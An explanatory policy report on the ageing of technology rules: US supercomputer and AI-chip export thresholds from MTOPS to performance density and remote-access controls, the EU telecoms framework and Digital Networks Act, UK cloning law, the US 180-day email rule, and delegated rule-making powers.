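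Congress slowed these increases. A defence act passed in November 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The President could raise this threshold, but first had to send Congress a report on foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security, and wait six months.

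The two levels could then change at different times. In August 2000 the licence limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS at once, but the notice level stayed at 12,500 until February 2001. For those six months a firm selling a 20,000-MTOPS machine to a Russian university needed no licence but had to notify the department and wait to see whether anyone objected. By the time the notice level rose to match, the administration had announced its next limit, 85,000. In October 2000 Congress cut the delay before a higher notice level could take effect to 60 days.

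A performance limit also did not establish who the customer was. Until August 2000, military buyers in the third tier faced a lower limit than civilian ones, so the system depended on telling them apart. A weapons institute run by the Chinese army obtained a Sun Microsystems computer in 1997, allegedly from a distributor in Hong Kong that had no licence. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 got 16 IBM computers by evading the rules, and Russia agreed to move them only after two years of negotiation.

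### Clusters of ordinary machines

By the late 1990s a buyer could do without a controlled computer by building a cluster, a large set of ordinary computers joined by software and network cables to work on one problem. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) that clusters made from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that the President had just set. A research centre in India, a third-tier country, had one of these clusters.

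Staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told the auditors that clusters were easier to build than to run, because without a vendor's software people had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. But knowledge of clusters was available worldwide, and an analysis at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, concluded that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single machine's performance. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and did not account for how fast the computer fetched data from memory or moved it between components. A government and industry group found in 1997 that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

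The reports that Congress required did not disclose these problems. The President's August 2000 report discussed clusters without mentioning that they had already passed the new limit. It covered 22 military applications, although a government-sponsored study listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene a panel of experts. The department replied that it was already studying the matter but gave GAO no evidence that it was.

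Some people still defended MTOPS, arguing that it gave everyone a common yardstick, that officials could raise the limit when necessary, and that an imperfect measure was better than none. In January 2001 President Clinton said he would rather end the controls, since no meaningful standard existed, but the 1997 act obliged him to keep them.

### The 2006 replacement

The Commerce Department convened its panel in 2004. The panel's formula, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind that scientific simulations need. MTOPS had also counted the short-number operations that cheap processors used for sound and video, which overstated those processors' scientific power by up to a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

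Under the new formula, an exporter multiplies each processor's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were typical of specialised supercomputers, and 0.3 for others. The total is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the limit for third-tier countries was 0.75 WT. A vector machine reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion operations per second (0.75 ÷ 0.9), and a non-vector machine at 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3).

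This did not stop anyone from building clusters. Officials took account of the clusters China already had and set the limit high enough to control mainly specialised machines, which were harder to copy. That was realistic, but it gave up much of the old aim of keeping powerful computing from certain countries.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reported that officials could not document why they had chosen 0.75 WT over other figures. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for countries of concern, with extensive conditions, and 28 of them would now need no licence. The Defense Department answered that listing every military use of a computer was impractical, which was probably true, but the law still required the list. GAO noted that the President's report did not indicate that the administration had asked Congress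 for relief from this requirement. In May 2003 the House had voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 act's rules on computer exports, as McLoughlin and Fergusson record.

The new limit needed raising too. By 2023 it was 29 WT and about to become 70, more than ninety times the 2006 figure.

### AI chips and the October 2022 limits

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that keeps the control list, began to restrict the chips that developers use to train AI models. The aim was to slow China's military use of AI. The bureau based these limits on the chip rather than the whole computer, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two tests:

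- Its processing performance was at least 4,800. To get this figure, an exporter multiplied trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.

The link-speed test mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. An exporter could sell any number of chips below the limit, but slow links would make those chips less useful together.

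Nvidia's A100, a standard training chip at the time, performs 9.7 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers. Under the 2006 formula it scored 2.9 WT with the lower weight (9.7 × 0.3) or 8.7 WT with the higher one, so a computer containing a single A100 was far below the 29 WT limit.

AI training mostly uses shorter numbers, on which the A100 is much faster. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 gives 4,992. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 therefore met both tests in 2022, narrowly on the first and exactly on the second. Officials had stopped counting short-number operations in 2006 because counting them exaggerated a computer's military value, but those operations were the reason for the 2022 controls.

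Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The chip's processing score was still 4,992, but it needed no licence because its link speed fell below the threshold. Nvidia made the same change to its next chip, the H100, and called the result the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the slower links were not much of an obstacle for engineers who planned around them.

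### Performance density

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed test and added performance density, according to a summary for exporters by the law firm Baker McKenzie. It also replaced the old processing score with "total processing performance", which counts two operations for each multiply-and-add step. This cleared up an ambiguity that exporters had complained about, since the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation". Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the parts of the chip made with advanced transistors.

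| Level of control | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Data-centre chips at the stricter level needed a licence, which officials would refuse by default for China. At the lighter level, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) let exporters notify the bureau and then ship if it did not object within 25 days.

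The A800's score of 4,992 now put it over the first limit, whatever its link speed. The density test covers designs split into smaller chips to stay under that limit. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. If Nvidia had cut the design in half and sold two chips, each would have scored 2,496, well under 4,800. But each chip's area would also have halved, to 413 square millimetres, so its density would still have been 6.04. That is above the 5.92 limit, so each chip would still have needed a licence.

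A fixed limit on chips also catches more ordinary products as they improve. The bureau therefore exempted chips that score under 4,800 and were not designed or marketed for data centres, such as many gaming chips. This exemption is less certain than a purely numerical limit, because people can argue about what a chip was designed for.

But the 4,800 limit does not go out of date in the way the MTOPS limits did. American policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals, which meant raising the limits as technology advanced. In 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, rejected that approach and said the aim was "as large a lead as possible". An unchanged limit serves that aim because it becomes more restrictive each year, as officials intended.

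### Where the chip limits stood in 2026

Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit the 2023 rule. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit. Nvidia made it by turning off much of the 814-square-millimetre H100, so its density is only 2.9, below the 3.2 limit. The H20 therefore escaped even the lighter level of control. But its memory was faster than the H100's, and memory speed matters a lot when a company runs a finished model for its customers. The formula left out memory speed, and GAO had criticised MTOPS for the same omission in 2000.

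In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with equally fast memory or links. That summer it said it would grant the licences. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips going to China up to the level of Nvidia's H200, if they were already on sale in the United States and met other conditions. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 limit. The threshold decides only who has to apply for a licence, so officials could reverse much of its effect without changing it.

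Chip limits also miss customers who rent computing power instead of buying chips. A Chinese company, for example, can rent from a data centre in Malaysia that holds the chips legally. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for chips going to overseas data centres that supply significant amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The same rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter files reports.

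Data centres must now investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Ownership is much harder to check than a chip's speed, and checking it is closer to the judgments about military and civilian buyers that officials abandoned in 2000.

### How long the repairs took

Officials have repaired these limits in two ways. They can change the number, which helps when ordinary products have exceeded it, or change the metric, which is necessary when it no longer tracks the risk or firms have designed products to get around it.

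| Repair | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Change the number | MTOPS increases announced in July 1999 | About six months to take full effect |
| Change the number | Increase to 190,000 MTOPS, announced in January 2002 | Two months |
| Change the measure | MTOPS to weighted teraflops | More than ten years from the first official warning |
| Change the measure | Link speed to performance density | Thirteen months |

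Officials could change a number quickly, even with Congress's waiting period, but they had to find every place where it appeared. One procedural section of the export regulations still used 500 MTOPS while officials raised the main limit several times. In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that officials had repeatedly overlooked that figure.

Replacing MTOPS took so long for several reasons. A study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments called it a poor benchmark in November 1995, but raising the limit was always easier than replacing the measure. The alternatives had problems too. Counting processors required a definition of a processor, and measuring memory or link speed required more confidential data from manufacturers. The 1997 act also named MTOPS. Once the panel had settled on a formula, the United States had to persuade the other members of the Wassenaar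 Arrangement, which by then had forty countries. They agreed in December 2005, and the American rule followed in April 2006.

The AI chip rules changed faster because the Bureau of Industry and Security could rewrite them alone. It issued the 2022 limits without first publishing a proposal, took comments afterwards, and used 43 of them to revise the rule. When commenters asked for more time before new limits took effect, the bureau replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Congress had imposed the same delay in 1997, when officials wanted to loosen limits and the danger was moving too quickly. A waiting period makes more sense for loosening a control than for tightening one, since buyers can use the notice to get round a tighter limit.

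Even the bureau was slow when the problem went beyond the chips themselves. In October 2023 it reported that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad, and asked cloud companies what rules might help. The rule on remote access came three years later. The government also left abandoned regulations on the books. In May 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip licences that the Biden administration had issued that January. It never enforced the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

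## Broad objectives and technology-neutral wording

Numerical limits go out of date quickly because they are precise. Some legislators have instead written laws general enough to cover future technologies. The European Union did this in 2002, when it replaced its telephone rules with a framework meant to cover new technologies as they appeared. In other cases, judges have had to decide whether older wording covered something new, such as a cloned embryo or an email left on a server for a year.

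### Who fills the gaps

Technology-neutral wording mainly affects what a law covers, while principles-based drafting affects how much it leaves open. A limit on a power station's emissions is technology-neutral, because the operator can meet it with any equipment, but it is still prescriptive. A duty to take "reasonable care" is both technology-neutral and principles-based.

Technology-neutral wording should keep a law from becoming obsolete when a technique does, and avoid putting newcomers at a disadvantage for doing the same job in a different way. Principles should let regulators change detailed requirements without new legislation and let firms look for cheaper ways to comply.

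Someone still has to decide what broad wording requires in a particular case. Firms decide first and risk being wrong. Regulators then issue rules and guidance, and judges settle disputes. In much European product law, legislators set broad safety requirements, and private standards bodies, in which manufacturers have a large say, write the technical details. Few of these people answer to voters, so critics complain that neutral wording can hide political choices inside technical ones. Neutral wording also works poorly when one technique is more dangerous than its rivals, or when a government wants to promote a particular technique.

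### Europe's framework of 2002

The EU fully opened telecoms to competition in 1998. The old monopolies still owned the wires into people's homes, and newcomers needed access to those wires. But cable television companies were starting to sell phone service, radio could replace the last stretch of wire, and the internet could carry both speech and television. A law that simply ordered the old monopolies to share their lines might have stayed in force long after anyone needed it.

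*Future-Proof Regulation against the Test of Time* (Ibáñez Colomo, 2022) examines how the EU designed its framework for electronic communications and how that design has aged. Legislators replaced the word "telecommunications" with "electronic communications". They defined a network as a system that conveys signals, whether by wire, radio, light or other electromagnetic means, and a service as something that wholly or mainly conveys signals over such networks. The framework therefore treated cable networks like any other network. Content, such as television programmes, stayed outside the framework because other laws covered it.

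They also separated the law's objectives from the remedies. The framework required national regulators to promote competition, develop the EU's internal market and protect citizens' interests. With some exceptions, such as universal service, it left regulators to decide which companies had to do what in each market, and to review those decisions every few years.

### How a market enters and leaves regulation

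The procedure is now in the European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive that updated the framework. A regulator might use it, for example, to decide whether the former monopoly must let rivals use its lines into homes.

1. It defines the market by asking what buyers could use instead. If a fibre line and a copper line do the same job for them, both are in the same market.
2. It applies the three-criteria test. There must be high and lasting barriers to entry, the market must not be heading towards effective competition in the period under review, and competition law alone must be unable to solve the problem. The Commission publishes a list of markets that it presumes meet all three criteria. A regulator can regulate a market that is not on the list if it proves that the market meets them.
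3. It checks whether any company has significant market power, which means that the company can act largely independently of its competitors and customers.
4. It chooses remedies from a menu. The mildest require a company to publish its terms or treat customers equally. Stronger ones require access at a controlled price, and the most drastic separate the network from the rest of the business. The regulator must choose the least intrusive remedy that works.
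5. It repeats the analysis, normally within five years, and withdraws the duties if it can no longer justify them.

At the last step, duties continue only if the regulator can show again that they are needed. Cave, Genakos and Valletti (2019), in *The European Framework for Regulating Telecommunications*, attribute the framework's long life largely to this flexibility. All three are economists, and one also worked for the European Commission.

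### Fewer regulated markets

The Commission's list had 18 markets in 2003, seven in 2007, four in 2014 and two in 2020. The two that remain are wholesale markets, in which network owners sell access to other companies. Over the same period cable companies became serious competitors and fibre began to replace copper, but neither change required a new definition. Operators argued that upgraded networks should be exempt from access duties, but the Commission consistently refused. In 2007 the German parliament exempted "new markets" anyway, which would have helped Deutsche Telekom's new network. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that a national legislature could not take that decision away from the regulator.

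Regulation has shrunk somewhat less than the shorter list suggests. Two of the four markets on the 2014 list were for call termination, the service of connecting a call to another company's customer. They came off the list after the 2018 Code required the Commission to set a single EU-wide maximum price, so their prices were still controlled.

The framework was better at producing low prices on old networks than at encouraging companies to build new ones. Cave and colleagues report that the EU's fifteen older members overtook the United States in fixed broadband subscriptions per person in 2007. But in 2011–12 only 54 percent of European households could get connections of at least 25 megabits per second, compared with 82 percent of American households. Several studies found that stricter access duties on fibre discouraged companies from building it.

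Technology neutrality was part of the difficulty in regulating fibre. Companies could run fibre all the way to each home, which was expensive, or run it to a street cabinet and use the old copper for the rest. Regulators who took neutrality seriously had no reason to prefer either. The European Commission was undecided from 2008 to 2010 about how to regulate fibre, and countries took different approaches. Germany and Britain made the former monopoly sell rivals a finished fibre service. France, Spain and Portugal made it share only its ducts and poles, and several competitors in those countries built their own fibre to homes.

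The framework was also designed to deal with a single dominant company. By the late 2010s many markets had three or four large companies. Such companies can keep prices high without a formal agreement, but court rulings had made this "collective dominance" very hard to prove. The EU's telecoms regulators asked for new powers, and the 2018 Code gave them limited ones.

### Skype, Gmail and WhatsApp

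The definition of a service became hard to apply once people could call and write to each other through companies that owned no network. WhatsApp messages did the same job as texts, but the customer's internet provider carried the signals, so it was unclear whether WhatsApp's service consisted "mainly" in conveying them.

The Court of Justice decided two such cases eight days apart in June 2019. It held that the framework covered SkypeOut, which let users call ordinary telephone numbers, because Skype took responsibility for the calls and paid telephone companies to complete them. It held that Gmail, which the German regulator had wanted Google to register as a telecoms service, fell outside the framework because internet providers did most of the conveying. Although the 2002 definition had looked neutral, it assumed that whoever offered communication would also carry it, because it described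 what a provider did with signals instead of what a customer used the service for.

By then legislators had fixed the definition. The 2018 Code, which applied from December 2020, added "interpersonal communications services", a category that covers both SkypeOut and WhatsApp, with lighter duties for services that do not use telephone numbers. Ibáñez Colomo treats the gap as a minor flaw, because the framework was meant to produce new rivals to the telephone companies. That argument is fair with respect to competition but less persuasive for duties such as connecting emergency calls, which protect people whether or not the provider has market power.

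The repair also had the side effect of extending an older EU privacy law's confidentiality rules to messaging apps, because that law borrowed its definition of a communications service from the telecoms framework. Some messaging companies had been voluntarily scanning messages for images of child sexual abuse, and they no longer had a clear legal basis for doing so. Facebook stopped scanning in the EU, and legislators had to pass a temporary exemption in July 2021.

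The framework did not cover content, and this gap was harder to fix. Telephone companies began to compete by buying exclusive rights to films and sport. Competition authorities filled part of the gap by attaching conditions to mergers.

### Roaming charges and impatient legislators

Ibáñez Colomo concludes that the design mostly worked but that EU legislators gradually abandoned it. His best example is roaming, the use of a mobile phone in another country. Regulators followed the procedure and found that no company had significant market power, so they had no grounds to control prices. The Commission also opened a competition investigation and closed it without finding an infringement. In 2007 the legislators capped roaming charges anyway, and in 2015 they voted to abolish them.

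The same 2015 law also imposed net neutrality on internet providers, whether or not they had market power, and the 2018 Code took termination charges out of the procedure.

He offers several explanations. Competition takes years to lower prices, while an expensive phone bill annoys voters immediately. Legislators feared that national parliaments would act separately if the EU did not. They also added new objectives, such as very fast networks, to a law that had put competition first. And people became less willing to trust markets and experts to produce acceptable results. He describes the legislature as inconsistent over time, and suggests that a lasting law needs some mechanism that deters legislators from departing from its approach.

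The legislators had a decent case. The procedure could establish whether roaming prices came from market power, but not whether Europeans should have to put up with them. Elected politicians are the right people to answer the second question, and the cap was popular. Ibáñez Colomo replies that frequent travellers tend to be better off, so abolishing the charges may make poorer customers subsidise richer ones. He also thinks legislators could have pursued their new goals inside the procedure. They later had to consider how to phase out the roaming rules as the market changed, which the original framework would have handled automatically.

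Feasey (2026) reports in *The Digital Networks Act* that some regulators got round the procedure too, by using mobile operators' spectrum licences to impose duties that the market-power rules would otherwise have prevented. Feasey is a former policy director of Vodafone, which had to comply with such duties, but he generally supports the framework.

### The Digital Networks Act

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2018 Code, a directive that each country writes into its own law, with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The Commission's *Digital Networks Act* (2026) attributes the 27 different national regimes to the use of a directive.

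The core of the 2002 design would remain. Cullen International's *The DNA explained no major overhaul of SMP access rules* (2026) notes that the three-criteria test stays, but that regulators would have to try lighter remedies before heavier ones, with a standard EU-wide access product as the new default. Regulators would therefore have less choice than under the original menu of remedies. Network operators had hoped for much more change. Mann's *Europe's telcos* (2026) reports that their trade body thought the draft mostly continued the status quo, apart from the rules on radio spectrum.

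The proposal also departs from the 2002 principles by dropping neutrality between copper and fibre. According to the European Parliament's *Digital Networks Act* summary, countries would have to switch off copper networks between 2030 and 2035, starting with areas where fibre reaches at least 95 percent of premises and affordable services are available. They would later switch off the rest, except where fibre is uneconomic and nothing else can adequately replace copper. Feasey expects the deadline to change little, since most operators will have retired their copper by then. The proposal changes the framework's objectives as well. The International Bar Association notes in *The Digital Network Act proposal* that competition would formally become an instrument of the framework instead of one of its objectives. In *Future-proofing Europe’s digital connectivity*, CERRE, a Brussels research centre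 on regulation, welcomes the addition of competitiveness and resilience to the objectives.

Parliament may add more specific rules. Telecom operators have long wanted companies such as Netflix to pay towards the networks that carry their traffic. The Commission proposed only voluntary cooperation and conciliation, but the Parliament's lead negotiator, Michal Kobosko, has proposed a new category for companies that account for at least 2 percent of the internet traffic reaching EU users at peak hours, with mandatory dispute resolution. Loi (2026), in *The Digital Networks Act’s Wrong Turn*, calls the figure arbitrary and asks how anyone would measure it across a decentralised internet. Her article appeared on a technology trade association's blog, so its opposition is unsurprising, but the measurement problem is real.

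The EU institutions have committed to finishing the negotiations by the end of 2027, according to *Europe's Digital Networks Act* (de Streel, 2026). If the result resembles the proposal, the market reviews will have lasted about a quarter of a century, in a law with more and more exceptions to them.

### Embryos without fertilisation

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from a new authority. It defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and covered an egg in the process of fertilisation. The drafters knew about the idea of cloning, so they banned the form they expected, which was replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo.

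In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. They had removed the nucleus from an unfertilised egg, inserted one from an adult sheep's udder cell and used electricity to start the egg developing. The Act's ban on cloning would not have covered the same method in humans, because the ban applied to embryos and the method used an egg. The result also seemed to fall outside the Act's definition of an embryo, because the egg was never fertilised.

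Ministers assumed that the Act applied, and in January 2001 Parliament approved regulations that let the authority license embryo research into serious diseases. Bruno Quintavalle of the Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed cloning, challenged the assumption in court. If he was right, scientists could clone human embryos without a licence, and Parliament would have to debate the whole subject again. A High Court judge agreed with him on 15 November 2001.

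Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act within three weeks of the judge's decision, and it became law on 4 December. The Act made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. It did not cover cloned embryos in laboratories, which remained unregulated until the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in January 2002.

In March 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the appeal ruling in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*. Lord Bingham read the words about fertilisation as marking when the Act's protection began, not as distinguishing between kinds of embryo. He reasoned that Parliament knew of only one way to make an embryo in 1990, so it could not have meant to exclude embryos made in other ways. He compared the question to an old law about dogs, which judges could not stretch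 to cats but could apply to an animal that people only later came to regard as a dog.

Judge O'Scannlain did the reverse with the Rio music player, although both laws had definitions that did not fit a new technique. One difference is that the purpose of the British Act was hard to dispute, because Parliament had plainly wanted no embryo outside the body to go unregulated. But Lord Bingham's reading reduced legal certainty. A scientist who read the definition in 2000 could reasonably have concluded that cloning needed no licence, and would have committed a crime by acting on that conclusion.

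The same Act contained some deliberately vague wording. It let the authority license tests to find out whether an embryo was "suitable" to place in a woman. Zain Hashmi had a serious blood disorder, and his parents wanted an embryo whose tissue would match his, so that the new baby's cells could treat him. Another campaigner, Josephine Quintavalle, argued that "suitable" meant only healthy. In 2005 the Lords held that the word could cover the mother's wishes, and that Parliament had left the authority to decide the limits.

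Parliament rewrote both provisions in 2008, broadening what the Act covered and setting out more precisely what it allowed. The new definition covers any live human embryo, along with an egg undergoing fertilisation "or any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". Parliament also repealed the emergency statute and allowed doctors to place only a "permitted" embryo in a woman, meaning one made from an ordinary egg and sperm with unaltered DNA. It replaced the authority's discretion over tissue matching with specific conditions.

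The ban on altered DNA had one planned exception. With Parliament's approval, ministers could make regulations permitting techniques that prevent serious mitochondrial disease, which mothers pass on through a small amount of DNA outside the cell nucleus. The House of Commons approved the regulations in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight babies born under the regulations. Their nuclear DNA came from their parents, and their mitochondria came mostly or entirely from a donor's egg.

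The definition still depends on the word "embryo", which the Act does not explain. In 2023 scientists reported using human stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to grow structures that closely resemble early embryos. It is unclear whether these are embryos in law, which is much the same problem that the cloning of Dolly the sheep raised.

### Email after 180 days

The United States regulated email more specifically, with worse results. Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in 1986, when few people used email. Users dialled in and downloaded their messages, and because storage was expensive, they usually left nothing on the provider's computer. A message still there after six months looked abandoned.

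The Act therefore drew a line at 180 days. To get a newer unopened message, investigators needed a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. They could get an older one with a subpoena, often without going to a judge, or with a court order that required weaker proof. They were supposed to notify the customer but could delay the notice. In the Justice Department's view, a message lost the stronger protection as soon as the recipient opened it.

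Then storage became cheap. Google launched Gmail in 2004 with a gigabyte of free space and encouraged users to keep everything. Old messages became a record of people's lives, but the law protected them less than a paper letter kept at home. The 180-day cutoff was in a statute, so no agency could change it.

Steven Warshak ran an Ohio company that sold Enzyte, a "male enhancement" pill. In 2004, investigators who suspected fraud asked his email provider to keep copies of his messages without telling him. They then used a subpoena and a court order to obtain about 27,000 of them, which he learned only in 2006. In December 2010 the Sixth Circuit held, in *United States v. Warshak*, that people can reasonably expect their emails to be private, like their letters and telephone calls. The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, therefore required a warrant whatever the email's age,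 and the 1986 Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it let investigators obtain emails without one. The court still let the prosecution use Warshak's emails because the investigators had relied on the Act in good faith.

The ruling bound only the courts in four states, but large email companies soon began to demand warrants everywhere. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that the 180-day distinction had no principled basis. In April 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require warrants, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Civil agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission had objected because they cannot obtain criminal warrants and wanted some way to get emails from providers.

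This part of the 1986 Act failed at its purpose of protecting private messages. The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, and the policies of a few companies protected them instead. The law professor Paul Ohm argued in 2010 that surveillance laws should name particular technologies, because an outdated law forces legislators to debate the subject again. The email rule counts against his argument, since it was plainly obsolete and Congress still left it in place. Britain closed its cloning gap in 19 days because almost nobody wanted it. Investigators benefited from the gap in American law, and some of them worked to keep it.

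### The case for general law

Gregory Dickinson, an American law professor, would like to see more outcomes like the *Warshak* ruling. In *Law Proofing the Future*, he argues for the common law over special statutes, relying on old principles such as liability for harm, freedom of contract and the punishment of fraud. He would keep new laws "rare, modest, and general".

He sees a recurring cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it. The Catholic Church at first welcomed printing as a "divine art" and later worried about what people were printing. Novels, comic books, films and video games all caused similar alarm. He thinks laws passed out of such fear go wrong for several reasons. Legislators cannot learn enough detail about a fast-moving field to write good rules for it. The companies with most at stake lobby hardest, so they help write the laws meant to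 restrain them. And American agencies now face so many procedural hurdles that they avoid making or updating rules and rely instead on guidance and informal enforcement, which the public can hardly see or challenge.

Most of his historical examples involve media, where the feared harm was to minds and morals and is hard to demonstrate. Physical dangers are a harder test. Americans could already sue for negligence in 1901, but that did not prevent contaminated antitoxin from killing thirteen children in St. Louis. Courts usually act after someone has been hurt, and damages cannot undo a death or a leak of private data. A licensing agency can stop a bad batch before anyone uses it. Judges can sometimes forbid a dangerous act in advance, but only if someone knows about the danger and proves it to them.

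Courts are also slow, and they can decide only the cases that people bring. The Lords ruled on the cloning question six years after Dolly was announced. The email question took 24 years, and it reached an appeals court only because prosecutors charged a man who could afford to fight. Dickinson could fairly answer that Congress never solved the email problem. But judges also have no technical staff, and American courts in different states can reach different answers on the same facts.

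Vague duties may favour large firms as well. A company with a legal department can estimate what a court will consider reasonable, and can survive if it guesses wrong. A small one may have to give up the product or buy insurance it can barely afford. Dickinson's evidence suggests that detailed rules can also put small firms at a disadvantage. After Mississippi passed a law in 2024 requiring social media platforms to verify their users' ages, Bluesky, a small rival to the big platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said that it lacked the means to comply. Small firms are less able to bear both the fixed costs of detailed rules and the uncertainty of vague ones. Legislators can limit both burdens by exempting firms that pose little risk. Europe's telecoms framework did this in part by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with market power.

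That framework is a hard case for Dickinson's argument. It was a special statute for a fast-moving industry, run by expert agencies of the sort he distrusts, yet for two decades the agencies mostly withdrew regulation as competition grew. They had to justify each duty again every few years, which few American agencies must do. But the EU's legislators behaved much as he would predict, adding specific rules when particular outcomes became unpopular.

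## Delegated powers to amend the rules

EU legislators took sixteen years to fix the definition of a communications service in their telecoms framework, and national regulators had no power to change it sooner. A legislature can avoid some delays like this by letting another body change the rules. American officials used such a delegated power to rewrite their encryption export controls four times in four years. Most regulators have less freedom, because legislatures usually limit what they may change, require them to consult, and keep some way to stop them.

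### Delegated and implementing acts in the European Union

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, pass most EU laws together. They can authorise the European Commission to amend or supplement parts of a law through a delegated act. The EU treaties allow this only for "non-essential" elements, so the legislators must make the main policy choices themselves.

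In 2022 legislators required phones, cameras and similar devices sold in the EU to charge through a common port. They put the choice of port, USB-C, in an annex and let the Commission amend the annex as technology develops. The Commission can replace USB-C if a better connector appears, but it cannot abolish the common port, because that requirement is in the main text.

A delegated act goes through these stages:

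1. The law defines the power's objectives, content, scope and duration. Many laws grant it for five years and renew it automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.
2. The Commission drafts the act, consults experts from national governments, and usually publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
3. It adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council. They usually have two months to object and can take two more. They can reject the act but not amend it.
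4. If neither objects, the act takes effect.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power. Objections are rare, partly because Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, not just of those who vote. But in March 2019 the Council unanimously rejected the Commission's list of countries with weak controls on money laundering, which included Saudi Arabia.

Implementing acts set uniform details for applying a law but cannot amend it. For example, they set the forms that companies use to notify the Commission under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. A committee of national officials votes on most drafts and can block one if a large enough majority opposes it. Parliament has no veto and can only object that the Commission has exceeded its powers.

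### Rule-making by American agencies

The US Constitution gives all legislative power to Congress. A statute that lets an agency make rules must therefore contain an "intelligible principle", meaning Congress must state the policy to pursue and the limits of the agency's authority. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for lacking one, both in 1935. One let the President ban certain shipments of oil without saying when he should. The other let him approve codes of "fair competition" for any industry. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the test "remarkably lax".

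A US agency that wants to change a rule normally publishes a proposal and invites comments, often for a month or two. It must then answer the significant comments and publish the final rule with its reasons. The White House reviews the most important rules, and the agency has to estimate their costs and benefits. Congress can overturn a rule by passing a resolution, which the President can veto. Before 2017, Congress had overturned only one rule this way.

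People whom the rule harms can then sue. Judges ask whether the agency had the authority, followed the procedure and explained itself adequately. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the safety agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the agency had not explained why it did not require airbags alone. By then the government had published about 60 notices on the subject.

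Agencies protect themselves by gathering more evidence and writing longer explanations, which takes years. Limits on chemicals in American workplaces show the result. Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970 and let it adopt existing standards in its first two years without the usual public comment. OSHA used this power in 1971 to adopt limits for hundreds of chemicals. In 1989 it tried to update 428 limits in a single rule. An appeals court struck the rule down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown for each chemical that workers faced a significant risk and that employers could feasibly meet the new limit. The 1971 limits came back, and most are still in force. Congress's auditors later calculated that the standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years each on average, and that one took 19.

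OSHA is an extreme case, since its statute and the courts require unusually strong evidence. American agencies were still issuing about 3,000 final rules a year in the early 2020s, most of them routine. The delays mainly affect expensive and disputed rules, which are often the ones that matter when a technology changes.

### *FCC v. Consumers' Research*

In the 1996 universal service law, Congress tried to plan for changing technology by describing universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" and requiring the FCC to update that level from time to time. The FCC must consider whether a service is essential to education, public health or public safety, and whether a substantial majority of households subscribe to it.

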